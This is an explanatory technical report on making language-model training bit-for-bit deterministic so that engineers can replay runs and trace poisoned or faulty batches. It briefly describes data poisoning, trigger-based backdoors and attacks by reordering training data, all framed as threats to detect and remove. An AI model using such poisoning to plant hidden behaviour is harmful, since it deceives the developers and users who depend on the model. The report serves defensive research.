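# Deterministic training for tracing data poisoning and regressions to specific batches

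## What deterministic training is, and how a batch affects a model

Deterministic training means training a machine-learning model so that a second run, from the same starting state and with the same data in the same order, produces a bit-for-bit identical model. Large neural networks are not normally trained this way. Two runs of the same job tend to diverge, mostly because chips round the numbers they add and do not always add them in the same order. Engineers can suppress these differences, though this slows training. Unlike an ordinary run, a deterministic run lets them test whether a particular piece of training data caused a flaw in the finished model. They go back to a point before the model was trained on that data, repeat the same training without it, and check whether the flaw is still there.

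A regression is a loss of quality, or a new unwanted behaviour, compared with an earlier version of the model. It can be an accident caused by bad data, a software bug or a failing chip. In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places examples in the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), a work on provable limits to such attacks, distinguishes attacks meant to make a model worse in general from those meant to induce one specific behaviour. One such behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing can miss it.

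### Training as a program

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts in steps. At each step, the program takes a set of examples, called a batch, computes the gradient (the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the model's error on those examples), and updates the weights once. A batch is usually too large for one chip, so the program splits it into microbatches that each fit on one chip and adds up their gradients before updating the weights.

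*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Gensyn trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters (weights), on 48 graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU handled a microbatch of 4 text sequences, each 4,096 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads). For most of the run, each GPU processed six microbatches before an update, so a batch held 1,152 sequences, or about 4.7 million tokens. The whole run took 80,957 steps. A single poisoned document would be a very small part of one batch.

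Most large models are trained with an optimizer, a rule that turns gradients into weight updates. The most common one, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Two models with the same weights but different averages would be updated differently by the same batch. In this report, "training state" means the weights together with the optimizer's running averages.

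Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, treats training as the execution of a program on this state. In simplified notation:

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Bₜ, rₜ, ηₜ)

Here Sₜ is the training state before step t, Bₜ the batch, rₜ the random seed (the number from which the program derives its random choices) and ηₜ the learning rate, which scales the size of the update. F stands for everything else: the training code, the software libraries, the number format and the hardware. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists similar factors that jointly determine a trained model, and warns that recording the seed may not be enough, because the random numbers a program draws also depend on how a distributed job schedules its workers.

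If F always returns the same output for the same inputs, two runs that start in the same state and receive the same inputs at every step will have identical states at every step. A developer can therefore recover any intermediate model without storing them all, by saving the training state occasionally, as a checkpoint, and recording the inputs of the steps in between. Running those recorded steps again from a checkpoint is called a replay. Gensyn saved a checkpoint of Open-1B every 100 steps, so recovering any state in the run takes at most 99 steps of replay. A counterfactual replay leaves out or changes chosen data and holds everything else fixed.

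### Grades of reproducibility

"The same inputs" can cover more or less, and claims about reproducible training differ a good deal in what they let vary.

Run-to-run determinism, the narrowest guarantee, means that the same job gives identical bits every time on the same machines with the same software. It doesn't cover a change in the number of chips. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for developers who train on the company's processors, warns that changing the GPU count, the way the work is divided or a library version can change the numbers even with everything else fixed. Layout invariance means that the bits also stay the same when engineers split the work differently across devices. Hardware invariance means that they stay the same on different chips, including chips from different makers.

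Donaghy's team claims all of this for Open-1B. The order of its training data does not depend on the size of the cluster, and its arithmetic follows one fixed order everywhere, so a single consumer machine can replay a step first computed on 48 data-centre processors. Microsoft's open-source library *RepDL* is also meant to make training bit-identical across different computing environments.

Much of what people call reproducible training falls below all three grades. Near-deterministic training fixes the seeds and records the data order, but lets arithmetic results vary in the last bits. Sources also differ in how they use "reproducible" and "deterministic". AMD's guide calls seeded runs "reproducible" and reserves "deterministic" for bitwise-identical ones, while Donaghy and colleagues use "deterministic" for one machine and "reproducible" for the stricter property across hardware. For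 runs too large to make fully deterministic, Hatta proposes that developers state in advance a tolerance and the statistical test for whether a rerun meets it.

A fair amount of evidence shows that exact replay works at moderate scale. Abdullah X replayed further training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model and matched all 2,775,208,960 parameters and the optimizer state. He used a single GPU and does not extend the claim to several. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports bit-exact replay of 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, all in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. Neither replayed the original training of a frontier model, which runs on thousands of chips for weeks.

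### A three-step example

Suppose a model is a single number that starts at 0. Each batch has a target, and training on a batch moves the model halfway to that target. Of the three batches, the first and last are clean and have target 1. An attacker has poisoned the middle one, which has target 10.

| Step | Batch | Target | Model, all batches | Model, poisoned batch left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
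| Start | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Clean | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Poisoned | 10 | 5.25 | 0.5 (no update) |
| 3 | Clean | 1 | 3.125 | 0.75 |

The poisoned update was 5.25 − 0.5 = 4.75. The damage at the end is 3.125 − 0.75 = 2.375, exactly half of that, because the last clean step halved the distance between the two runs. Each further clean step would halve it again. With ten clean steps after the poisoned update instead of one, less than 0.005 would remain.

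The poisoned batch moved the model by 4.75 when it arrived, but removing it from training would change the finished model by only 2.375. Data attribution estimates the second kind of effect, usually without a replay. It estimates how a model's behaviour would change if given training examples were removed or reweighted. An engineer who tried to repair the finished model by subtracting the saved poisoned update would get 3.125 − 4.75 = −1.625, which overshoots the correct value of 0.75 and has the wrong sign.

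"The model without the batch" also needs a definition. The table shows the result of skipping step 2. If a clean batch with target 1 replaces the original instead, the model ends at 0.875. Both are reasonable counterfactuals, but they give different results. Removing a batch correctly is harder with a real optimizer such as AdamW, which changes the weights even when the gradient is zero, because it uses running averages of past gradients and shrinks most weights slightly at each step. Abdullah X's rule is to keep every removed example's slot in the schedule, give it zero weight, and skip the update if nothing else is left in the batch. On a 160-million-parameter model, he compared this with closing the gaps, which moves later examples into earlier batches. The final weights differed in all four tests, even though the retained data were identical.

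The toy model makes the task look easier than it is, because its poisoned and clean runs approach each other at a fixed rate whatever the later batches contain. In a neural network, each batch's gradient depends on the current weights, so a change at one step alters the effect of every step after it.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) tested how long a single row of training text affects a model. They trained 32 language models of 124 million parameters in matched sets, with bit-identical weights within each set up to step 199. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the batch's 256 rows with a row containing a short passage, leaving one run in each set unchanged as the twin. Fifty steps later, models trained on a given fluent passage predicted it measurably better than matched models trained on another, for all eight random seeds. By the end of training, they could no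 longer detect this difference. The test was sensitive enough to detect an undiminished effect for only one of the two fluent passages, so the fading is less certain for the other.

So far this resembles the toy, except that the weights of the altered model and its untouched twin moved further apart. The distance between them was about 1.4 at step 249 and about 237 at the end, roughly 44% of the distance between models trained from different seeds. A row of random characters produced nearly the same distance as fluent prose. One row in one batch moved the weights a long way without leaving a detectable trace of its content, at least on the measures used and at this small scale. The distance the weights move is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a batch influences behaviour.

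### What exact repetition is for

Determinism is meant to help with three tasks: finding the step where a fault entered, testing whether a suspected batch caused it, and building the model that would have existed without that batch. All three are possible in principle with ordinary training, but they are much harder when two identical runs give different models.

Finding the step where a fault began is hard because faults surface late. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a debugging system that ByteDance uses on its training runs. The paper ranks three ways of comparing two runs, from loosest to strictest: checking whether overall behaviour, such as the curve of the training error, looks alike; whether the internal numbers agree within some tolerance; and whether they agree bit for bit. Error curves are noisy and average over millions of operations, and a tolerance wide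 enough to stop false alarms can also hide a real fault. In one case, a faulty run and a correct one had exactly the same training error at step 3,080 and differed by 0.00001, on a value above 4, at step 3,081. That difference is too small to see on a chart, and it would mean nothing between two runs that drift anyway. A software bug caused this fault, but the same reasoning applies to faults caused by data. An engineer can also look for when a behaviour appeared by replaying training from a checkpoint and testing the models in between, but an inexact replay produces different models from those in the original run.

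Drift does the most harm to tests of a suspected batch, because a counterfactual replay is meant to change only one variable. In the toy example, suppose uncontrolled arithmetic shifts the result of every run by up to 3 in either direction. The replay without the poisoned batch should end at 0.75 but could end at 3.1, almost the same as the original, so the noise can hide the batch's true effect of 2.375. Real runs can drift this badly. When Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model again from the same seed, initial weights and data order in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the resulting models behaved only slightly more alike than models from different seeds. Near-deterministic reruns can still settle the question if the effect is large or if there are enough runs to average out the noise, but large training runs are usually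 too expensive to repeat that many times.

Engineers who build the model without the batch also need a way to verify that they have built it correctly. With exact replay, two engineers who start from the same checkpoint and leave out the same data must get identical bits, so they can check their work by comparing models. If replay is not exact, each engineer still gets a clean model, but the two models may differ from each other and from the original in many ways unrelated to the poison. The engineers would then have to rerun tests that the original passed, without presuming that the new models will pass them.

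### What "without retraining" can mean

Descriptions of these methods often promise a repair "without retraining", and the phrase covers at least three very different amounts of work.

Undoing a poisoned batch can require no computation. In the toy example, an engineer might discard everything after the last clean checkpoint and keep 0.5, but this loses the last clean batch as well as the poisoned one. Subtracting the stored update takes almost no computation and gives −1.625. Neither method produces the model that would have existed without the poisoned batch.

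Removing bad data can mean replaying only the end of a run. From the checkpoint at 0.5, one step with the last clean batch gives the exact answer, 0.75, without rerunning step 1. This is the favourable case, which requires the bad data to have arrived late and close together. In one of Abdullah X's tests, the data to be removed came late in the run, and the replay covered about 41% of the steps.

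Removing bad examples can also mean replaying nearly the whole training run. A replay has to begin before the first affected batch, so the position of the earliest bad example determines how much must be replayed. If m bad examples lie at random positions in a single pass through the data, the first comes on average about 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the expected share to replay is about m/(m + 1). That is half the run for one example, 95% for 20, and 99.9% for the 1,013 scattered examples that X removed from the 2.8-billion-parameter model. His replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

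## Why identical runs diverge and how training is made deterministic

Two runs of the same training job drift apart mainly because of how computers add long lists of numbers.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers hold the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, so between 1 and 2 the numbers it can represent are 2⁻²³ apart (about 0.0000001). Adding half that gap to 1 lands exactly midway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds the result back to 1. The grouping of a sum can therefore change its value:

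(1 + 2⁻²⁴) + 2⁻²⁴ = 1

1 + (2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴) = 1 + 2⁻²³

In the first line, rounding removes each small number when it is added to the 1. In the second, the two small numbers are added together first, and their sum is large enough to affect the result. Regrouping three or more numbers can therefore change a sum, although swapping the two numbers in a single addition never does.

The relative error can be much larger when big numbers cancel. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic this gives 0, while subtracting 10⁸ from 10⁸ before adding 10⁻⁶ gives the correct 10⁻⁶.

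In training, the gradient of a single weight is a sum of contributions from every token in the batch, about 4.7 million tokens in most steps of Open-1B. Adding them one after another would be far too slow, so a GPU divides the sum among many small processors and then combines their partial sums. Each way of dividing the sum groups the additions differently, which changes the rounding.

### Where the order changes

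Some of this variation occurs even when the same job runs twice on the same chip. The best-known case is in attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. Each token has a query, a key and a value, and attention compares each query with the keys of other tokens. During the backward pass, which computes gradients, the widely used program FlashAttention gives each processor on the GPU its own block of keys and values. The gradient of one query needs a contribution from every block, so many processors have to add to the same number in memory. By default they use atomic additions, which ensure that no contribution is lost but let processors add in whatever order they finish, and that order can change from run to run.

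The software may also use a different kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. An operation usually has several kernels. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that libraries choose among them based on input size, hardware and sometimes a quick timing test, and that different kernels add in different orders. Some, for example, use split-K, which divides one long sum among several processors to keep them busy when there is little other work.

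Dividing a job across several GPUs changes the grouping again. Engineers usually combine several methods. Data parallelism gives each GPU different examples, tensor parallelism cuts up the weight matrices, and context parallelism divides long texts. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, show that tensor parallelism affects only some layers. If each GPU computes different outputs of a layer, nothing has to be added across GPUs, and their number makes no difference. In other layers, each GPU holds only a slice of the inputs X and the matching slice of the weights W, and the result is a sum over all C GPUs:

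XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

If an output is the sum of eight terms, two GPUs add four terms each and then combine two partial sums, while four GPUs add two terms each and then combine four partial sums. The rounding differs because the same terms are grouped differently.

The network connecting the GPUs also affects the result, because NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, selects how to combine partial sums based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network's layout. When Donaghy and colleagues added up the same partial gradients on a single device, the result agreed with NCCL's to about one part in 100 billion, but not bit for bit.

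Random number generators cause much larger differences than a change in the last digit, and they do so from the first draw. A program may use them to set the initial weights or for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The same seed produces different sequences on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, because each has its own generator. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the number a weight receives can depend on how the program divided the work.

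### How far small differences grow

Pham and colleagues (*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, 2020) repeatedly trained identical networks and found that the software's parallelism and arithmetic alone could shift accuracy by up to 2.9%. Summers and Dinneen (*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, 2021) found that changing a single bit in the initial weights could produce very different final weights. They concluded that training is unstable, so the size of the initial disturbance hardly matters.

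Training in fewer bits makes this sensitivity worse. Many language models train in BF16, a 16-bit format. MXFP4, a newer format, stores each number in 4 bits, with one shared scale per block of 32 numbers. Rhyner and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on two GPUs and on four, and compared the next tokens it predicted as most likely. Changing the GPU count altered 18 times as many of these predictions in MXFP4 as in BF16. Repeating the two-GPU run gave identical bits in both formats, so splitting the work differently caused the changes. They measured this before any training, so the result shows how sensitive a single pass through the model is, not how differences accumulate.

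A likely reason is that coarse formats turn tiny differences into large ones. Before scaling, an MXFP4 number can only have a size of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so a value just below 2.5 is rounded to 2 and one just above it to 3. Something similar happens in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Zhang and colleagues point out that a slight change in the model's numbers can send a token to entirely different experts.

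Rhyner and colleagues also followed the differences through 200 training steps. In one test they changed the number of GPUs, or the way the GPUs shared the work, every 40 steps. With ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, the training error matched that of an uninterrupted run on one GPU for the first 40 steps and differed from then on. The gap reached 4.2% on educational web pages and 3.0% on computer code. In another test they trained the same model on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with the same starting weights and data order. The two training errors differed from the first step, typically by about 1% but at worst by 13% on the web pages and 20% on the code.

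A trained model's accuracy can also vary with the number of GPUs it runs on. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using one, two, four and eight GPUs, and its accuracy varied by more than 4%.

None of these results is wrong, since each grouping of a sum is as legitimate as the others.

### Making the same machine repeat itself

Run-to-run determinism requires the same order of operations each time, whatever that order is. PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks, has a setting that makes it use deterministic kernels where available and stop with an error at many operations that lack one. Engineers also fix the random seeds and turn off the timing tests that choose between kernels.

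This setting does not guarantee identical outputs when the batch size or number of GPUs changes. Rhyner and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 32 questions with deterministic BF16 arithmetic, always choosing the most likely next token. When they asked the questions one at a time, the model gave identical answers every time. When they put four questions in a batch, 3 of the 32 answers changed. When they also spread the model over four GPUs, 7 changed.

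Summing numbers in a fixed order adds little overhead for most operations. Qiang and colleagues explain that matrix multiplications are already deterministic unless the kernel splits a sum between processors, which is rarely worthwhile with the large batches used in training. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually compute each sum on a single processor. Operations that process each number separately have no order of addition that could vary.

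The attention backward pass is the difficult part to make deterministic. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the processors must add their contributions in a fixed order. The obvious approach, in which all processors start with the same query, wastes time because each processor must wait for all the earlier ones to finish adding their results.

Qiang and colleagues showed that much of this waiting comes from a poor schedule. Their method, DASH, has each processor start with a different block of queries and then work through the rest in a cycle. With three processors and three query blocks, the schedule looks like this:

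| Time slot | Processor A | Processor B | Processor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 |
| 2 | Query block 2 | Query block 3 | Query block 1 |
| 3 | Query block 3 | Query block 1 | Query block 2 |

Block 1 always receives contributions from A, then C, then B. The other blocks also have a fixed order, and no two processors need to add to the same block at once.

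In most language models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so about half the pairs of blocks need no work. FlashAttention-3's deterministic schedule gains almost nothing from this, because processors with little to do sit idle. Suppose n processors work through m attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), and each pair of blocks takes time c to compute and r to add. In the researchers' model, the total time is about

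m·n·(c + r) + (n − 1)·r

which is the same as if every pair needed work. DASH pairs the processor with the most work with the one that has the least, the second most with the second least, and so on. That reduces the time to

m·(n + 1)·(c + r)/2

or roughly half. Qiang and colleagues call their model a simplification, and on real GPUs the attention backward pass ran at most 1.28 times as fast as before.

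*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic kernels for a much larger model. The larger of DeepSeek's two models has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek found that the order of addition varied mainly in the backward pass, so it changed three operations there.

- **Attention.** The ordinary kernel used atomic additions to collect the gradients of keys and values. DeepSeek gave each processor its own area of memory, and the GPU adds up these areas in a fixed order at the end.
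- **Experts.** Processors on several GPUs sent results to the same area of memory on another GPU, and the position of each result depended on which arrived first. DeepSeek now works out the order of the tokens beforehand and keeps a separate area for each sending GPU.
- **A small matrix multiplication.** One multiplication, in the connections between layers, has only 24 outputs, too few to keep a GPU busy when the batch is small. DeepSeek therefore kept split-K, but stores each partial sum separately and uses a second kernel to add them in a fixed order.

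DeepSeek also made its kernels batch-invariant, which means that a token's result is the same to the last bit wherever the token sits in a batch. To do this, it replaced NVIDIA's standard matrix multiplication library with its own and stopped using split-K in most cases. During text generation, it uses two attention kernels, one that handles a whole sequence on a single processor and one that spreads it over several. It designed the second to add in exactly the same order as the first.

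Batch invariance is useful for counterfactual replay. Removing an example makes the batch smaller, so a library may choose a different kernel, which changes the rounding for all the remaining examples. The two runs then differ for a reason unrelated to the removed example's content. Abdullah X's rule of keeping each removed example's slot, with zero weight, also helps because the batch stays the same size.

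*DeepSeek-V4* is good evidence that a leading developer considers deterministic kernels worth the effort at trillion-parameter scale. It describes how the kernels work but does not support this description by comparing two complete training runs.

Run-to-run determinism is no longer guaranteed if an engineer updates a library, compiler or driver, or if a chip occasionally miscalculates. This can be useful, because when a deterministic job gives different results on a rerun, the engineer knows to look for a fault in the hardware or software.

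### Keeping the result when the split changes

A replay often has to run on fewer GPUs than the original training run. It can produce the same bits only if the order in which it adds numbers does not depend on the number of GPUs.

Zhang and colleagues solve this for tensor parallelism with tree-based invariant kernels. They cut each long sum into equal pieces and always add the pieces in pairs, then add the pairs in pairs, and so on. With eight pieces, the grouping is

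((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

A single GPU can do all the additions itself. With two GPUs, each adds one half, and they do the last addition together. With four, each adds one pair. The brackets stay in the same place, so the rounding is the same too. This works only if the additions inside each GPU and those between GPUs follow the same tree, so the researchers wrote new kernels for both. The method suits splits into powers of two, and they tested it on one, two, four and eight GPUs.

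Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to fix a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, such as vLLM, and train the model with another, such as PyTorch's FSDP. The generating software often splits the model over several GPUs by tensor parallelism, and the training software often does not, so the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer even with the same weights. The training update is designed for answers produced by the model being trained. If the probabilities differ, the model in effect learns from the answers of a slightly different model, which can make training unstable. They report that using their kernels in both vLLM and FSDP reduced the difference in probabilities to zero.

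Deterministic generation also matters for tracing faults in reinforcement learning, where the model's own answers are the training data. An engineer who removes a batch halfway through a run and replays the rest has to generate new answers from that point on, because the changed model would have written different ones. Unless generation is deterministic, some of those answers will differ from the original run's for reasons unrelated to the removed batch.

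However, tree-based kernels don't make a whole training run layout-invariant. According to Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of existing systems, these kernels handle changes in batch size and tensor parallelism, only partly handle changes in data parallelism, and don't address context parallelism, different hardware or the backward pass.

Open-1B instead has the replaying machine imitate the original cluster, which had 48 GPUs, eight in each of six machines. Within each machine, the GPUs exchange their pieces of the gradient without doing any arithmetic, then add them in order from the first GPU to the eighth. The six machines then combine their totals in pairs, as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6). To replay a step on one computer, the program does each GPU's computation in turn and adds the results in the same groups. Donaghy and colleagues designed it to combine each pair as soon as both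 totals are ready, so it never has to store all of them at once.

This explains how a single computer can match a cluster, but the grouping still comes from the original arrangement of six times eight. A cluster with a different arrangement would have to reproduce that grouping to get the same bits. Rhyner and colleagues also note that Donaghy's team claims to support any number of devices but reports no replay on a different number. Donaghy's team did test whether training was repeatable on the original cluster. Training stopped and restarted several times, and each time the program repeated some steps it had already done. The team compared hashes of the repeated results (short fingerprints that change if any bit changes) with those from before the interruption.

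### Matching bits on different chips

Different chips can produce different results even when they add in the same order, because they do not all round at the same steps. Gensyn trained Open-1B using RepOps, its library of reproducible operations, which handles these differences one by one. Donaghy and colleagues describe several of them.

Many chips can compute a × b + c in one fused step that rounds once, while others multiply, round, add, and round again. In arithmetic with two significant digits, separate steps turn 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.7 into 1.7 − 1.7 = 0, because 1.69 rounds to 1.7. A fused step gives −0.01. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, automatically determine when to fuse the steps. RepOps forces every device to use separate steps.

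Devices also differ in how they handle subnormal numbers, which are so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer digits. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while ordinary processors and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default. RepOps makes every device replace them with zero, following Gensyn's general rule that if one device cannot do something, none of them does it.

Even simple division can give results that differ in the last digit between processors. An ordinary processor divides by 6 directly, whereas an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/6. Open-1B divides to compute averages at every step, so its software multiplies by the same precomputed value everywhere.

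RepOps uses a counter-based random number generator, which computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i. Any device can therefore produce the same number for the same position, however the work is divided. An ordinary generator produces each number from its current internal state, so the result depends on how many numbers the program has already drawn.

This requirement also affects which training methods are practical. Engineers often stabilize low-precision training with stochastic rounding, which rounds each number up or down at random, favoring the nearer value. *DeepSeek-V4* uses it for some of the gradients that its GPUs exchange. Donaghy and colleagues point out that stochastic rounding rules out bitwise reproducibility unless a counter-based generator supplies the random numbers. When Open-1B's 8-bit arithmetic became unstable in early experiments, they fixed it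 without randomness by recalculating the spacing between the allowed 8-bit values from the current weights at every step.

Even with all these precautions, adding numbers in a fixed order may not give identical results on GPUs from different makers. GPUs do most of their low-precision arithmetic in special matrix units, and Rhyner and colleagues warn that different makers' units round intermediate results differently. Software cannot control this rounding. The alternative is to round only after the sum is complete, since an exact sum is the same in any order.

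Open-1B already does this in places. Its matrix units multiply 8-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in 32 bits. For the gradients of attention queries, it uses 64-bit numbers with a fixed number of binary places, which can be added exactly for the same reason.

CertiSum, the method of Rhyner and colleagues, applies this idea to MXFP4. Every MXFP4 number is a small whole number times a power of two, so all the products in a sum are whole-number multiples of some common unit. The usual 32-bit format can hold any whole number below 2²⁴ exactly. If the absolute values of all the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, no partial sum needs rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. The condition uses absolute values because large numbers can cancel to give a small total even when some of the partial sums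 needed rounding.

If all the blocks have the same scale, the largest possible product is 12 × 12 = 144 units, so the GPU can add more than 116,000 products with no risk of rounding. Different scales lower this limit, because the common unit must be small enough for the block with the smallest scale. On educational web text, Rhyner and colleagues found that 24 binary digits were enough for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results.

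Checking every sum individually would take about as much work as computing it. CertiSum instead records three figures for each row of numbers: the sum of their sizes (L), the largest size (M) and the sum of their squares (Q). For two rows a and b, the sizes of the products cannot add up to more than the smallest of

L_a·M_b, M_a·L_b and √(Q_a·Q_b)

For example, the products of the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 2) are 4, 2 and 6, which add up to 12. The three limits are 24, 21 and about 17.1, so the program can cap the total at about 17.1 without multiplying the rows. Each row is used in thousands of sums, and its same three figures can be reused in all of them.

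If the limit is below 2²⁴, CertiSum keeps the GPU's ordinary fast result, which is then guaranteed to be exact. Otherwise it runs two tighter checks that take more compute, and if those fail, it recomputes the sum exactly with wider numbers. For attention and nearly all the multiplications that produce weight gradients, the checks would rarely succeed, so CertiSum uses the exact method from the start.

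Partial sums from different GPUs must also stay exact until they are all added together. For example, one GPU might have 2²⁴ + 1 and another −2²⁴. Rounding the first to 32-bit floating point gives 2²⁴, so the total becomes 0 instead of 1. The groups of 32 numbers that share a scale must stay the same too. CertiSum defines these groups by their position in the full matrix, regardless of which GPU holds them, so any split has to fall on a multiple of 32.

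The tests are encouraging but small. Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips, using one GPU and then four. The training error matched bit for bit at every step, and the final weights and optimizer averages matched too, but the four GPUs never split a sum between them. A second experiment, on AMD chips only, did split sums between GPUs. It moved a run through five arrangements of one, two and four GPUs, and the results again matched exactly. The method works only if the chips' matrix units keep at least 24 binary digits while they add, which the researchers say engineers should check for each type of chip.

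### Changes in software

A method that fixes the order of addition works only as long as the code keeps that order. A new library version may include a faster kernel that groups numbers differently, and a new compiler may fuse steps that the old one kept separate. DeepSeek faced this problem when comparing new kernels bit for bit with older hand-written ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, it matched its compiler's rules for simplifying formulas to those of NVIDIA's compiler and turned off optimizations that trade accuracy for speed.

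Exact addition depends less on the details of the code, because two correct programs that add the same numbers exactly and round the sum once in the same way must get the same answer, even if one is rewritten from scratch. But CertiSum's bits also depend on exponentials, logarithms and the optimizer's own arithmetic, and Rhyner and colleagues had to supply shared lookup tables and rounding rules to make these match on both makers' chips. Anyone who wants to replay a run long after it finished therefore needs to keep the original software with the checkpoints. If the run has only run-to-run determinism, they also need the same kind of hardware in the same arrangement.

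## Recording which data entered each training step

Bit-exact arithmetic guarantees that the same inputs give the same weights, but an engineer still has to know what the inputs were. At step 43,737 of the Open-1B run, for example, the gradient grew to more than 50 times its typical size. To find out why, the engineer has to read the text in that batch, and replaying the run without it also requires knowing what every later batch contained.

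Engineers can recompute the order of the training data from a fixed rule, as in Open-1B, or read it from a log written during training, as in Abdullah X's system. They need the order as well as a list of the documents, because an attacker can damage a model or give it a backdoor just by reordering clean training data, as *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed.

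### How ordinary loaders change the order

A data loader is the part of a training program that reads examples from storage, shuffles them and groups them into batches. Large datasets are split into many files, called shards. To keep the GPUs supplied, a loader usually runs several processes that read ahead in parallel, each with its own shards and random number generator. Donaghy and colleagues point out that such a loader may repeat the same order on the same cluster but produce a different one when the number of GPUs changes.

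Suppose a dataset has eight examples, a batch holds four, and each GPU gets an equal consecutive share of the data:

| Cluster | Share of each GPU | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 1–4, 5–8 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Four GPUs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

If example 3 is poisoned, it enters at the second step on two GPUs and at the first step on four. An engineer who replayed the run with a different number of GPUs would look for the poison in the wrong batch.

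Restarting a job can also change the order of the training data. The Kempner Institute's *Stateful dataloader*, a guide to training with PyTorch, warns that the shuffling changes if a job resumes with a different number of loader processes, even when the program has restored its saved position. An engineer who changes that number to speed up reading could therefore alter the order by accident.

Some data loaders don't repeat their order even when nothing changes. TensorFlow's *TFDS and determinism* shows two readings of the same image collection with file shuffling turned on, one starting with image 568,017 and the other with image 43,790. Changing how the loader alternates between files also changes the order.

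For ordinary training this hardly matters, since one random order is usually about as good as another.

### How Open-1B fixes the order

Donaghy's team arranged all of Open-1B's training text into one numbered sequence of windows (W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on) before dividing it among GPUs. The sequence depends only on the training seed (42) and the lists of files in the dataset.

The program first draws at random which source will supply the next document. The team chose what share of the tokens should come from each source, but documents differ in length, so the program divides each share by the source's average document length and scales the results to add up to 100%:

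| Source | Kind of text | Share of tokens | Chance of supplying the next document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | Web pages | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 13.3% | 17.9% |
| The Stack v2 | Code | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Science and mathematics | 8.0% | 1.6% |

The scientific documents are about five times as long as the web pages, so the program draws them less often.

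Within each source, a second random number generator shuffles the order of the shards. Its seed combines the training seed, a hash of the source's name and the number of the current pass through that source. A third generator shuffles the documents inside each shard, and its seed also includes the shard. The team hashed the names with SHA-256 instead of Python's built-in hash function. Python's function normally gives a different result each time a program starts, so a restarted job would have shuffled the shards differently.

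Next, the program joins the chosen documents end to end, with a separator token after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The model takes the first 4,096 tokens as input and learns to predict the next token at each position, so the last position needs one extra token as its target. Documents average 1,356 tokens, so a window usually contains pieces of several documents, though a long document can span several windows.

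A fixed schedule then gives each step a consecutive range of windows. In the opening phase, when a batch held 768 windows, step t (counting from 0) used windows 768t to 768t + 767. Within a step, window m goes to GPU m mod R, the remainder when m is divided by the number of GPUs, R. Window 1,000 therefore belongs to the second step regardless of R, but it goes to GPU 40 if there are 48 GPUs and to GPU 8 if there are 32. The number of microbatches in a batch should also be divisible by R, or some GPUs will sit idle. A main-phase batch has 288 microbatches, so 32 GPUs can process nine each, but 40 GPUs can't share them equally.

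To stop and resume, the program saves its position in the sequence:

- the number of documents it has used from each source
- the number of the current pass through each source
- the exact state of the generator that picks sources
- the tokens left over from the last cut

The leftover tokens are easy to overlook, but without them the next window would start at the beginning of a new document instead of partway through the old one, shifting the contents of every later window. The saved position contains no GPU information, so it works on any cluster.

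### Jumping to a step

Documents vary in length and the program draws their sources at random, so nobody can calculate directly which documents are in Open-1B's window 50 million. An engineer has to replay the sequence from a saved position, which takes some reading and shuffling but doesn't involve the model.

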